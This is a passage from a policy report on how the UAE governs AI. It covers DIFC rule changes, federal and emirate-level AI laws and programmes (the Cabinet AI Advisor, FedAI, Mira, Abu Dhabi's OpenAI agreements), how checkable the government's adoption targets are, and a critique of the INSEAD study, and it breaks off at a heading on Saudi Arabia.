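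On 18 June 2026, four days after Sheikh Mohammed approved the Authority, the DIFC proposed changes to this rule. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner June 2026* (2026) reports that they would strengthen safety and accountability requirements and further define the role of the Autonomous Systems Officer, the person in a company who oversees these systems. According to LexisNexis (2026), a new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise certification schemes, and comments were due by 18 July. A company could then use a recognised certificate as evidence that its AI meets the rules. At the end of July, Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner July 2026* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

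The DIFC could revise an existing AI rule because it already had a data protection law, a regulator and two and a half years' experience with the rule's first version. The federal government still has to finish the regulations for its 2021 data protection law. A financial district with a limited range of businesses is much easier to supervise than a whole country, but the size of the mainland does not explain why the regulations are missing.

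The legal boundary between the zones and the mainland may also be changing. Emirates 24/7's *UAE issues new Federal Decree-Law on financial free zones* (2026), published on 29 November, reports that the government has issued a new decree-law on financial free zones. Companies in the zones should check whether the law affects their data rules.

### What federal AI law exists

Before December 2026, the UAE had no standalone federal law on developing or using AI, as Al Tamimi noted after the Authority's announcement. The new decree-law has changed that only for government. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Bulleri, Mounir and colleagues, 2026) finds no general duty for companies to disclose their use of AI, no requirement for boards to have an AI committee, and no special rules on directors' liability when AI causes harm.

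General laws still apply to AI. If a warehouse robot injures a worker because its owner ignored repeated warnings, the worker could claim for negligence under the Civil Transactions Law. Copyright law limits the use of other people's work in AI systems, and the cybercrime law covers false information and unauthorised access. Latham & Watkins also lists a 2018 law that lets the Cabinet grant temporary licences and exemptions to innovative projects that existing rules do not cover. The UAE's AI charter of June 2024 has twelve principles, including human oversight and reducing bias, but it is not binding.

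The December decree-law could apply to some private-sector work. According to Al Bayan, it allows the Cabinet to regulate the use of AI in some professions that federal entities oversee, if the head of the relevant entity proposes it. For example, an accountant in private practice might have to follow federal rules on using AI to prepare an audit.

#### The planned health AI law

Healthcare is the first sector for which the government has publicly ordered a federal AI law. On 18 May 2026 the Cabinet approved drafting a law on smart health applications and AI, according to the Dubai Media Office. The law would cover how organisations develop, license, accredit, operate and use AI health systems. It would also set safety and quality standards, protect patients' rights, govern health data and define who is legally liable when something goes wrong.

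The Cabinet approved only the drafting, and no finished law appears to have followed by early December. In the meantime, many of the rules depend on the emirate. Dubai's health regulator requires independent checks of AI systems and does not let them replace a doctor's decision, according to Latham & Watkins. Health AI that uses Abu Dhabi patient data needs that emirate's authorisation. A company selling software that reads chest X-rays may therefore need to satisfy two local regulators.

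The planned law is supposed to include ways for federal and local authorities to coordinate. The X-ray company would benefit most if one approval counted everywhere, but local regulators might not want to give up their own checks. The liability rules will also be hard to draft. If the software misses a tumour and the doctor relies on it, a court would need to know how to divide responsibility between the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

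#### The gap in official statistics

In August 2026, a Federal National Council committee found no clear national rules for AI in official statistics. Its report, covered by Emarat Al Youm, was about statistics, open data and the country's competitiveness. The committee did not claim that anyone had misused data, but it wanted rules in place before anyone adopted AI tools because a lack of rules could make it harder to keep data secure.

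The committee also reported that the UAE led the Middle East in international rankings of AI readiness and open data, although it still trailed advanced countries. These rankings are consistent with the committee's main finding, because a country can publish plenty of data and still have no rule on what its statisticians may enter into a chatbot.

The December decree-law probably does not close this gap. It lets federal entities give AI systems only the data that an authorised purpose requires, but it does not cover AI that cannot act on its own. It would therefore not apply to a statistician who asked a chatbot to summarise confidential survey answers. The PDPL would not apply either, because the statistics centre is a government body. Other confidentiality rules might still prohibit the request.

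### Illustration: one property group under several sets of rules

A hypothetical property group has two companies. The first is in Dubai, outside any free zone, and rents out flats. The second is in the DIFC and runs an investment fund. Both use AI to screen applicants. The rental company also has a contract to run an AI agent that assesses housing aid applications for a federal ministry.

| Activity | Main rules | Regulator |
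|---|---|---|
| The rental company's AI screens tenants | PDPL | UAE Data Office on paper, none working in practice |
| The rental company checks a tenant's credit record | Federal credit information legislation, where it covers the data | The authority responsible under that legislation |
| The fund's AI screens investors | DIFC data protection law and Regulation 10 | DIFC commissioner of data protection |
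| The rental company runs the ministry's agent | December decree-law and the ministry's contract | The Cabinet has still to decide |

Khalid, who lives in Sharjah, applies to rent a flat and to invest in the fund, and software rejects both applications. He can ask the rental company for a human review under Article 18 of the PDPL. If it ignores him, his complaint should go to the Data Office, but for now he can realistically only try to persuade the company or find a claim he can take to court. He can complain to the DIFC commissioner about the fund's decision, even though he lives outside the zone, because the company that rejected him is inside it.

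Suppose Khalid also applies to the ministry for housing aid, and the agent recommends refusing him. The ministry would have to tell him that AI had a substantial role, unless secrecy or security prevented it. The rental company could not treat the agent as an ordinary private system, because the December decree-law also covers contractors carrying out government tasks. The PDPL might also apply, depending partly on whether Khalid's application counted as government data.

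If the group's rental company sends tenants' payment histories to its fund in the DIFC, the PDPL's rules on foreign transfers do not seem to apply, because the DIFC is in the UAE. But the rental company would need the tenants' consent or one of the exceptions in Article 4, and the fund would have to follow DIFC law once it received the records. The fund would also need to check the DIFC's transfer rules before sending anything back.

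A group that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do as much of its screening as possible through the rental company, which has no active data regulator. A more careful group might apply the DIFC's standards to both companies. This would cost more now, but the rental company would have less to change if the Authority began enforcing the PDPL.

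## What the federal government has carried out since June 2026

In the six months after Sheikh Mohammed approved the Authority, the federal government trained staff, surveyed its own services and launched an AI system for ministers. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform for building agents, and announced Mira, an assistant that will help the public use government services. It has published targets for much of this work but very few results. The main announcements credit other bodies, not the Authority.

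### Workshops, June to August

Within days of the approval, 600 employees of the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs attended a workshop in Dubai on converting their own work, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). Both bodies had set a goal of 75%. TradeArabia reports that the ministry's goal covers its operations, services and specialised functions, while the court's covers only its services. The court could therefore meet its goal without using agents for internal jobs such as checking contracts.

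The ministry plans to assess how ready each type of work is, train staff, try out specialised agents and then use them throughout the ministry. Neither account gives dates for these stages. Both bodies also created an award for their three best agents, and the ministry wants its winners to have a "measurable impact". If it published the measurements, outsiders would have some of their first evidence on how well federal agents perform.

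On 1 July Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council reviewed the project's progress, Emarat Al Youm reported. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategic work, according to *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), a state news agency report carried by webindia123. The strategic part of the project covers seven areas, including policy, forecasting, government performance and international competitiveness. Officials discussed how to classify tasks and how to stop entities from building the same thing twice. The workshop took place more than three months into the two-year project, and Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister for strategic affairs, described it as the operational start of this work.

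Another workshop dealt with data and technology. Al Olama chairs this part of the project, which gives him the formal role that the early announcements did not. Ali Al Hammadi's Gulf News article *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* describes plans for FedAI, which will let federal entities use commercial AI models as well as open-source models hosted on nationally controlled infrastructure. The entities will access all of these models through a single secure entry point, the National AI Gateway.

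The same workshop introduced a self-assessment that uses technical and operational criteria to determine whether a system is agentic. A common test is better than letting each ministry write its own definition. But the article does not list the criteria or mention anyone who will check the answers, and a ministry with a deadline has a reason to classify its own chatbot as agentic.

### An AI adviser for the Cabinet

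On 2 September the Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, which analyses the policies, laws and programmes that come before ministers. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the system has 32 specialised AI advisors. They estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with national priorities and practice in other countries, and make recommendations. The system will also follow up on ministers' decisions.

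If a ministry proposed a higher fee for work permits, one advisor might estimate the extra revenue, another the cost to small businesses, and a third might check what neighbouring countries charge. Ministers would then receive a recommendation along with the proposal. The official text does not specify how the 32 advisors divide the work, or whether they are separate systems or one model with 32 sets of instructions. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among separate systems.

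The government says the system must protect the confidentiality of Cabinet business, meet national cybersecurity standards and draw its recommendations from an "approved set of inputs and sources". The last requirement should make it harder for a false claim on a website to end up in advice to ministers, but it also gives whoever approves the sources some influence over the advice. For example, if the approved sources include surveys of businesses but not of workers, the advisors could miss the permit fee's effect on employees.

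The ministerial council, which reviews proposals before they reach the Cabinet, will also use the system. A mistake in the system's analysis could therefore get through both stages if neither group of ministers checked it independently. The official account does not mention accuracy tests or a way for a ministry to dispute the analysis of its proposal.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a second system, for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The stated aims are speed and continuity of work. The account refers to a "governed framework" but does not specify which steps require a minister, so it is unclear whether the system would only draft decisions and collect ministers' approvals between meetings or do more.

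### What the 90-day cycle produced

Each of the 50 federal entities at the 10 June workshop had until about 8 September to finish its 90-day assignment. The official texts did not make clear whether the assignment was to launch a service or only to plan one. On 9 September the ministerial council discussed the results of the project's first phase, and the evidence from that meeting suggests that the entities only had to produce plans.

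According to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), the first phase focused on building skills, surveying and assessing government services, operations and tasks, and setting priorities. The council also reviewed projects that ministries and other entities had submitted, which the government would launch "in the coming phase". Al Bayan's Arabic text also puts these launches in the future.

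Neither account mentions the 90-day cycle by name, and some entities may have launched a service without a national announcement. The officials running the project probably know how many launched one because, according to Middle East AI News, they planned in June to monitor the entities regularly and help them launch on time. They could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing how many entities had met the deadline.

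A slow start would not necessarily be a bad sign. An entity that spent the summer finding out that its records were out of date did something more useful than launching an agent that relied on them. The survey may be the most valuable product of the first phase, because the government needs to know how much work it does before it can tell when it has converted half of it. It has not published the totals.

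The project's second phase adds a laboratory for testing how customers experience agentic services, and competitions in which employees develop their own solutions.

### The annual meetings and a new set of targets

In September Sheikh Mohammed promised that the federal government's annual meetings, held from 8 to 10 November, would review government entities' progress in using AI. Emarat Al Youm reports that the ministerial council discussed AI and digital transformation there, along with employment, energy, investment, biodiversity and national statistics. Its report of the session contains no figures on agents, though ministers may have presented some in other sessions. On the first day of the meetings, Al Gergawi said the UAE would redouble its efforts and deliver faster results, according to The National's *UAE will move forward 20 years for every year it is set* (2026).

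Two weeks later, on 25 November, the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project. The state news agency's account, published in Gulf News as *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), lists five main targets. The right-hand column shows what information an outsider would still need in order to check the targets.

| Target | Information needed to check it |
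|---|---|
| Agentic AI supports 50% of operations, services and procedures | The total number of each, and what counts as support |
| 80,000 federal employees receive training | What an employee must do to complete the training |
| At least 90% of agentic models and systems run on secure government infrastructure | The number of systems and where each one runs |
| Operations and the development of strategies take at least 50% less time | How long they take now |
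| The quality and accuracy of government outputs improve by 90% | The current level, and what a 90% improvement means |

The last target cannot be taken literally. An office that now gets 80% of its decisions right would have to reach 152% to improve that figure by 90%. The government may want to cut mistakes by 90%, which would take the office from 20 wrong decisions in every hundred to two. It may also want 90% of outputs to be accurate, which would allow ten wrong decisions in every hundred, five times as many as under the first reading.

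The Cabinet approved FedAI on the same day, and 17 companies and other partners joined it two days later. Entities will be able to share what they build, so one ministry could use another's agent for reading invoices without paying to develop it again. The Cabinet also added a section on buying AI to the government's financial policies and approved a "zero trust" security policy, under which systems check every user and device each time, even inside the network. This is sensible preparation for agents that can open records in several departments. The announcements do not give the number of entities that have an agent working on FedAI.

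#### Mira

Sheikh Mohammed unveiled Mira, an AI assistant for government services, on 23 November, but the public cannot use it until March 2027. It will start with priority services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). The government wants to make all its services available through Mira by the end of 2027, and the Cabinet has instructed federal entities to connect theirs.

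People will describe what they need in their own language, and Mira will work out which entity is responsible, find information the government already has and prepare the documents. A nurse who has just moved from Manila to Dubai could ask in Tagalog how her husband can join her, without knowing which department handles family visas. This would be an improvement even if an official still made every decision.

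Al Gergawi said more than 1,000 people were working to make the UAE the best in the world at government services. That figure, like the number of workshop participants and partners, measures effort. The first useful measures of Mira's results will be the share of requests it completes, how often it makes mistakes and how long people wait for help when it cannot handle a request.

### What the Authority has done in its own name

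The main federal announcements after June do not credit the Authority with any appointment, standard, platform or agreement. It may have acted without much publicity, but several pieces of work within its announced functions were credited to others.

| Work | Body or officials credited |
|---|---|
| Guide to designing government services with AI agents | The project's National Committee |
| Self-assessment of what counts as agentic | Presented at a workshop by the project's Higher Committee |
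| September trip for chief AI officers | The AI Office and a Dubai government AI centre |
| FedAI | Approved by the Cabinet |
| Mira | Approved by the Cabinet and presented by Ministry of Cabinet Affairs officials |
| AI and digital economy agreement with Pakistan | Ratified by the Cabinet |

The design guide is the clearest example, because writing standards for government services is one of the Authority's main tasks. Under the guide, entities should build assistants that can understand a request, take authorised steps and follow it through, while protecting privacy and offering human help when needed. On 2 September, the UAE Government portal attributed the guide to the National Committee, although staff who will move to the Authority may have helped write it.

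One of the three merged bodies was still working under its old name in September. Al Bayan's *50 رئيساً تنفيذياً يستكشفون أحدث تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) names the AI Office as an organiser of a trip to the United States that month, three months after the announcement that the Authority would absorb it. More than 50 chief AI officers from federal and local entities, with other government staff, were to spend five days visiting Stanford University and companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The article calls Al Olama a minister and does not mention that he chairs the Authority.

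It also gives better evidence than earlier sources that federal entities have chief AI officers, though it does not give their number.

On 2 September, the Cabinet reconstituted the board of the Federal Geographic Information Centre, another public body that works with data, and named its chairman and vice chairman. The official account of the meeting mentions neither a board nor a director general for the Authority. The Cabinet also approved moving the federal government's finance and personnel systems to the cloud, without naming the Authority as the body in charge.

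Al Olama has nevertheless been active. He chairs the data and technology work, and on 27 November he appeared with Sheikh Hamdan at the announcement of FedAI's first partners. Gokulan again identifies him as a minister. He seems to have gained influence over the project before the Authority gained a visible role. Abu Dhabi's agreements with OpenAI do not give the Authority such a role, because they belong to the emirate's own programme.

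### What 308 million transactions can show

The most detailed performance figures since June describe the year before the project began. In September the Cabinet published these results for federal digital services in 2025:

- more than 308 million digital transactions
- 1,633 digital services
- 88.5 million visits to government websites
- 15.8 million app downloads
- 92% customer satisfaction with priority services
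- 471 digital transformation projects

Federal entities completed an average of about 844,000 digital transactions a day, or roughly 189,000 a year per service. An agent could therefore save many people time or quickly inconvenience them, depending on how well it works.

These figures can't be used to judge whether agentic AI has improved anything, because they cover the wrong year. The Cabinet also did not publish matching figures for 2024. It reported that satisfaction "rose" to 92% without giving the earlier level, so the size of the increase is unknown.

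The satisfaction figure also excludes services that the government does not class as priorities, and the official account does not describe the survey method. People who give up halfway through a form may never receive a satisfaction survey, and they would not be counted among completed transactions. A service could therefore score well on both measures even if its most frustrated users gave up.

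Even a rise in transactions would be hard to interpret. If Mira combined the requests for a newborn's identity card, passport and health record, three transactions could become one while the service improved. The government wants to collect information only once, so it should not judge its success by the number of transactions.

The Cabinet reported that the UAE ranked first in the world for AI adoption and second for satisfaction with government services. These international rankings do not show whether ministries are using AI agents. A country could lead the adoption ranking because its residents use chatbots at work, even if its ministries had no agents.

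### How to count half of government

Based on 2025 figures, the government would need to convert about 817 of its 1,633 services if the 50% target is measured by number of services. If it is measured by transactions, the converted services would need to account for about 154 million of 308 million, which might take far fewer services.

The government has not published how many transactions each service handles, so the following split is invented. If the 50 busiest services handled 4 million transactions each, or 200 million in total, the other 1,583 would handle the remaining 108 million, an average of about 68,000 each.

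| What the government converts | Share of services | Share of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 39 of the busiest services | 2% | 51% |
| 817 of the smaller services | 50% | 18% |

The second approach would let the government announce that it had met the target even though 82% of transactions had not changed. Ministers who want quick results might prefer it because small services with simple rules are probably easier to convert, but most people would notice the first approach far more.

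Another weakness of counting services is that officials can change the total. The Cabinet recently reported that the Sheikh Zayed Housing Programme had combined related housing services into a "Housing Bundle". This should help applicants, but bundling on a large scale would also reduce the number of services the government has to convert. If it combined 400 of its 1,633 services into 40 bundles, it would have 1,273 services left and would need to convert 637 instead of 817. Converting a bundle might also count the same as converting a single form.

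The official wording also varied in the spring and has kept changing since. The account of the workshop for the 600 employees referred to procedures instead of sectors, and the August account referred to tasks. The November strategy returned to procedures, but two days later Sheikh Hamdan again included sectors. Renewing a driving licence is one service, but it might involve ten tasks. An agent that did five of them would have converted half the tasks, but the driver would still have to wait for a clerk to do the rest.

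Mira could make the problem worse. For example, it could collect the documents for a passport renewal and send them to an official, who processes the application as before. That renewal would count as agentic if officials included every service connected to Mira, but not if they included only services in which an agent also does most of the work behind the scenes. Under the broader definition, the government could claim almost 100% by the end of 2027, months before the April 2028 deadline.

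The government could make its target checkable by publishing the number of services, operations and tasks its first-phase survey found, and keeping the list of them fixed until 2028. It would also need to mark which ones it had converted and publish the test it used to decide. Anyone could then work out the percentage, and bundling services or changing the unit would no longer affect it.

The number of public service transactions that agents completed without staff finishing or redoing the work would be even more informative. The government already publishes the total number of digital transactions. If agents completed 30 million of 308 million, their share would be just under 10%, regardless of how many services had an agent. Publishing the number for each service, along with how often officials later reversed the result, would also show whether the agents' decisions were good as well as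 fast.

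## Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's own AI programmes and the limits of federal coordination

The 50% target covers only federal work. The emirates handle many everyday services, including business licences and land registration. Abu Dhabi and Dubai also run their own AI programmes. The Authority's announced task is to align federal and local projects, but Abu Dhabi already has an AI council, a department that can fine those who break its digital rules, and AED 13 billion to spend by 2027.

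### Abu Dhabi's AI council

In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The council develops and carries out policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler, chairs the council, and Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, its crown prince, is vice chairman.

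The ruler enlarged the council twice in 2025. The first resolution, which Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) dates to 12 February, increased its membership from six to nine. The second, in October, added two more members, according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025). They were Humaid Abushibs, president of the UAE Accountability Authority, and Ahmed Al Kuttab, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement.

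The federal ministers of industry and investment are also members, so the council has some links to the national government. But neither Al Olama nor Al Gergawi is a member.

When the council met in October 2026, Al Bayan described it as Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research. Its members discussed a joint UAE-US AI campus, open-source models, the recruitment of specialists and the emirate's progress towards a government that relies fully on AI by 2027.

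### The department that sets the rules

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) runs Abu Dhabi's digital government. Its founding law, in the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023), merged the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority with the emirate's human resources authority, its school of government and its government support department. The law transferred their staff, assets and obligations to DGE as their legal successor.

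DGE's remit includes AI, cybersecurity, government data and shared computer systems. It sets standards for Abu Dhabi's government entities, checks whether they comply and reviews their digital projects. Violations of the law or DGE's rules can bring fines of up to AED 10 million, a much stronger means of enforcement than the reports TDRA could send to the Cabinet. The emirate's Executive Council, which runs its government, can exempt an entity from some or all of the rules.

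DGE also approves electronic connections between Abu Dhabi entities and "other entities", which seems to include federal ones. The emirate's land department, for example, would probably need DGE's approval to open its register to a federal tax agent.

### AED 13 billion and a 2027 deadline

DGE launched its digital strategy in January 2025. The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government* lists these targets for 2025 to 2027:

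- digitise and automate all government processes
- run all government operations on sovereign cloud computing
- put more than 200 AI solutions into government services
- add more than AED 24 billion to the emirate's GDP
- create more than 5,000 jobs

The budget averages about AED 4.3 billion a year, nearly 5% of the federal government's total expected revenue for 2026.

In a review of its first year, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) repeated most of these targets but did not say what share of processes had been automated or how many AI solutions were in use. It did report that 95% of public sector employees had completed AI training and that every Abu Dhabi government entity had a chief digital and AI officer.

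According to the review, TAMM, the emirate's app for government services, had 3.8 million users and more than 1,150 services, and AI resolved 95% of requests. DGE does not explain what counts as resolving a request. The review also states that TAMM eliminated more than 36 million visits a year, while a separate customer experience strategy reduced visits to service centres by 400,000. These figures probably measure different things. The larger one may include every online transaction as a visit avoided, even those by people who stopped going to government offices years ago.

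In October 2025 Abu Dhabi added AutoGov to the app. It can renew licences, pay bills and book routine health appointments without a new request each time. Ruba Al Hassan, a DGE director general, said of car registration, "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it." AutoGov is optional, but *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) found the limits of consent less clear for health records. Clinics can share records through the emirate's health data exchange without written consent, and it is uncertain whether patients can refuse AI analysis while still letting doctors use their records for treatment.

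### The OpenAI agreements

On 2 November 2026 Sheikh Khaled met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the state news agency's account.

| Parties working with OpenAI | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Government | Help officials check applications against regulations |
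| ADNOC and the technology group G42 | Use OpenAI's models across the oil company's operations |
| Mubadala, a state investor, and G42's subsidiary Inception42 | Analyse investments and assess risks |
| Inception42 | Spread AI through government, business and education in the UAE over five years |

The heads of DGE, ADNOC, Mubadala and G42 all sit on Abu Dhabi's AI council. This helps explain how the emirate could combine government, energy and investment in one set of deals, but it also leaves few senior people who could judge those deals independently.

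The government agreement covers a project called Machine-Readable Government. Staff convert selected regulations into a form that AI systems can use, and the AI checks applications against them. Each assessment can be traced to the relevant rule, and an official makes the final decision. The computing takes place in UAE data centres.

The first pilot, with Abu Dhabi's food safety authority, is already checking food imports. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) notes that this is the only pilot so far and that the announcement does not give the number of services that will follow.

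Tracing each assessment to a rule should make some mistakes easy to find. If the system rejects a shipment of cheese under a rule about meat, the officer can see the error immediately. But if it approves the cheese because it missed a recent import ban, the rule it cites may be valid, and the officer would have to know about the ban already to notice the mistake.

*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the partnership began early in 2026 and that the project is supposed to cut processing times from days to minutes. *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI* (Rasheed, 2026) describes a similar cut for industrial transactions, from five days to five minutes. Such reductions are plausible where most of the time is spent waiting. If a file sits in a queue for two days before an officer spends 30 minutes on it, reducing the check to five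 minutes could clear the queue. But officers will save little time if they reread all the regulations, and if they approve every recommendation, the AI will in effect make the final decision.

DGE also plans to add AI agents to its workforce to raise productivity. In July, Yasir Al Naqbi argued in *We need AI to make government more human, not less* (2026) that AI would free employees for more complex work rather than replace them. That will hold only if departments keep those employees once AI does their routine work.

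Abu Dhabi may acquire a financial interest in OpenAI, whose models help check the emirate's permits. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for the company. If Abu Dhabi's funds invested, the emirate might be slower to switch to a competitor.

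### Digital Dubai

Dubai also merged its digital bodies before the federal government did. Digital Dubai, created in 2021, combined the emirate's smart government, data, statistics and electronic security bodies.

Dubai's 2015 data law separates open data, which anyone may use, from shared data, which only certain bodies may exchange. A federal ministry that wanted a Dubai record would therefore need to know how Dubai had classified it. Dubai also published voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019. Its 22 chief AI officers answer to the emirate, so the Authority does not command them directly.

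### What the Authority can require and what it must negotiate

The constitution leaves most local administration to the emirates, and the June announcement gives the Authority only an "alignment and integration" role there. The table is based on the assumption that a founding law will eventually give the Authority the powers described in the announcement.

| Subject | What it could require | What it would have to negotiate |
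|---|---|---|
| Federal databases and AI agents | Compliance with its standards | Little, except with federal bodies that have their own legal powers |
| An emirate's connection to a system the Authority runs | Technical and security conditions | Whether the emirate connects at all |
| An emirate's own records | Nothing | Access, format and the speed of corrections |
| An emirate's own AI agents | Nothing | Testing, human review and notices to the public |

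The Authority's best source of influence is probably the conditions it sets for connecting. An emirate that wants federal records has a reason to accept federal security rules. But federal agents also need the emirates' land and licence records, so either side could obstruct the other.

The Authority's founding law could give it more power by requiring emirates to supply specific records, much as the ambulance authority's law requires local services to supply information. But Abu Dhabi and Dubai could use their vetoes in the Federal Supreme Council to resist ratification.

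In practice, agreement between a few people may matter more than these formal limits. The president also rules Abu Dhabi and the prime minister also rules Dubai, so each can give instructions at both levels of government. Officials from different governments also meet. In October, Al Bayan reported that Sheikh Hamdan, Dubai's crown prince, had attended a meeting of Abu Dhabi's technology research council. UAE Pass, which TDRA built with the two emirates' digital authorities, is good evidence that cooperation can work without a direct order.

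But leaders cannot settle every technical detail. According to *What we do* on DGE's website, the department sets Abu Dhabi's digital strategy "within the broader context of the UAE's digital policy". That leaves plenty of room for two departments to follow the same national policy and still build incompatible systems.

### Illustration: a café licence and a residence permit

Lina, a hypothetical foreign resident, owns a café in Abu Dhabi. The emirate licenses the café, and the federal identity authority holds her residence record. In this example, she needs a valid residence permit to renew the licence and a valid licence to renew the permit. Both expire on 1 March.

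Lina has authorised AutoGov to renew the licence. In February, AutoGov requests her residence status from the federal identity authority through the Government Service Bus. The first problem could be consent, because Lina gave Abu Dhabi permission to act for her, but the federal authority might require separate permission for this exchange. If the message asking for it goes to an old phone number, the renewal stops without her noticing.

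Abu Dhabi marks the licence "under renewal", but the federal system has only the statuses "valid" and "expired", so it treats the licence as expired and rejects the permit renewal. AutoGov then rejects the licence renewal because the permit has run out. Each agent has followed its own rules, but Lina can no longer legally open her café.

A clerk might spot the circular problem and make a phone call, but the agents need a rule agreed in advance, such as treating a licence under renewal as valid for 30 days. The Authority could propose that rule, but the federal identity authority is outside the merger and DGE answers to Abu Dhabi. If Lina complained to the federal service about the permit and to TAMM about the licence, each could truthfully say the other record was the problem.

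The collect-once policy would not fix this by itself, because both governments already have all the information they need but disagree about what it means.

Coordination also affects how far an emirate can speed up its own services. *How Abu Dhabi aims to halve the time it takes businesses to open* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the emirate plans to cut business setup time by 53%. If setup took 20 days, including eight for federal checks, Abu Dhabi would have to cut its own 12 days by 88% to reach that target alone.

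### Faster trials or duplicated systems

The case for separate programmes is that an emirate can try something without waiting for the whole country. Abu Dhabi launched AutoGov six months before Sheikh Mohammed announced the federal project, and 17 months before the public is due to get access to Mira. A bad update to the food import system would affect only one emirate's border checks. Rashid credits Abu Dhabi's money and direct authority over its departments for its progress. Al Hassan said that eight government groups agree on the goal before they meet, and that their meetings are now discussions with "no more fighting".

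Separate trials could also show which rules on human review work best. If the emirates published comparable results, the Authority could base a national standard on them.

The case against separate programmes is that governments pay for similar work more than once and then pay again to connect it. The federal Cabinet launched its AI adviser on 2 September 2026. Fifteen days later, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Mira and TAMM will also do some of the same things. Smaller emirates may not be able to afford their own versions, so the quality of the services people receive could depend even more on where they live.

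The number of connections also grows quickly. Linking the federal government and all seven emirates directly to one another would take 28 links, while a shared exchange would take eight. The Government Service Bus already provides much of that exchange, but it cannot ensure that two departments define a valid licence the same way.

Much of the benefit of separate trials comes from the apps and agents, and would remain if the underlying records were compatible. Abu Dhabi could therefore keep TAMM and its OpenAI models but agree with the Authority on a common format for licences, addresses and land ownership. Machine-readable regulations would be a sensible place to start because only one pilot is running, so Abu Dhabi could still change its format fairly easily. Each new service will make that harder.

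## Saudi Arabia and Britain as evidence on merging data, AI and digital bodies

When Sheikh Mohammed approved the Authority, Middle East AI News wrote that the merger removes the fragmentation that research "consistently identifies as the primary barrier" to government AI. The study it cited is about the UAE and does not measure what mergers achieve. Saudi Arabia and Britain have longer records of organising this work. Saudi Arabia founded a single authority for data and AI in 2019 but has a separate one for digital government. Britain merged its central digital and AI teams in January 2025, then put its digital service and its AI policy under different departments in July 2026.

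### The INSEAD and Yango study

The business school INSEAD and the technology company Yango Group launched their study in Abu Dhabi on 14 May 2026, a month before the Authority was approved, according to Yango Tech's *How governments scale AI*. The researchers, led by Professor Peter Zemsky, interviewed senior officials and AI leaders in the UAE. They also reviewed how Britain, Singapore, the United States, the EU and China approach AI in government, according to INSEAD's *New research reveals how the UAE is rethinking AI in Government*.

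Middle East AI News' *The UAE has cracked the code on government AI* lists the five barriers they found:

- fragmented and poorly governed data
- weak coordination between government bodies
- too few people who understand both policy and technology
- procurement rules that do not suit AI, which developers improve in stages
- limited capacity to evaluate impact, risks and unintended consequences

A merger could plausibly help with data and coordination. It would help less with the other three, because a merged body would still have to hire the same scarce staff and buy software under the same rules.

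Interviews can show that officials struggle to share data, but not whether a merger would fix the problem. To find that out, researchers would need to compare government work before and after a merger, and INSEAD describes no such comparison. Suppose a ministry needs one approval that used to involve both TDRA and the AI Office, and another from the federal identity authority, which is outside the merger. If the first approval drops from 60 days to 30 after the merger, and the second drops from 60 to 40, then something else probably explains 20 of the 30 days saved on the first, and the merger might have saved only ten.

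The study credits the UAE's progress to sustained leadership, the redesign of whole areas of public service, and the strategic use of procurement and partnerships. That progress all predates the federal merger, and much of it came from emirates running their own programmes. Dubai, for example, collected 183 ideas for using AI from 33 entities and narrowed them to 15 projects. This suggests that government bodies can coordinate well without merging.

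The study is also not fully independent. Its contributors included representatives of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement and the state investor Mubadala, and it discusses these bodies' work or praises their government. Yango sells AI systems, and one of its directors, Victor Butenko, co-wrote the study, according to Yango Tech's *AI as Public Infrastructure*.

Independent evidence is better for the barriers themselves. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, cites a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, in which 62% of responding organisations had struggled to use AI because they lacked access to good data. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, double the rate of other projects. The OECD advises starting with small, controlled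 experiments, which a government can run with or without a merger.

### Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority

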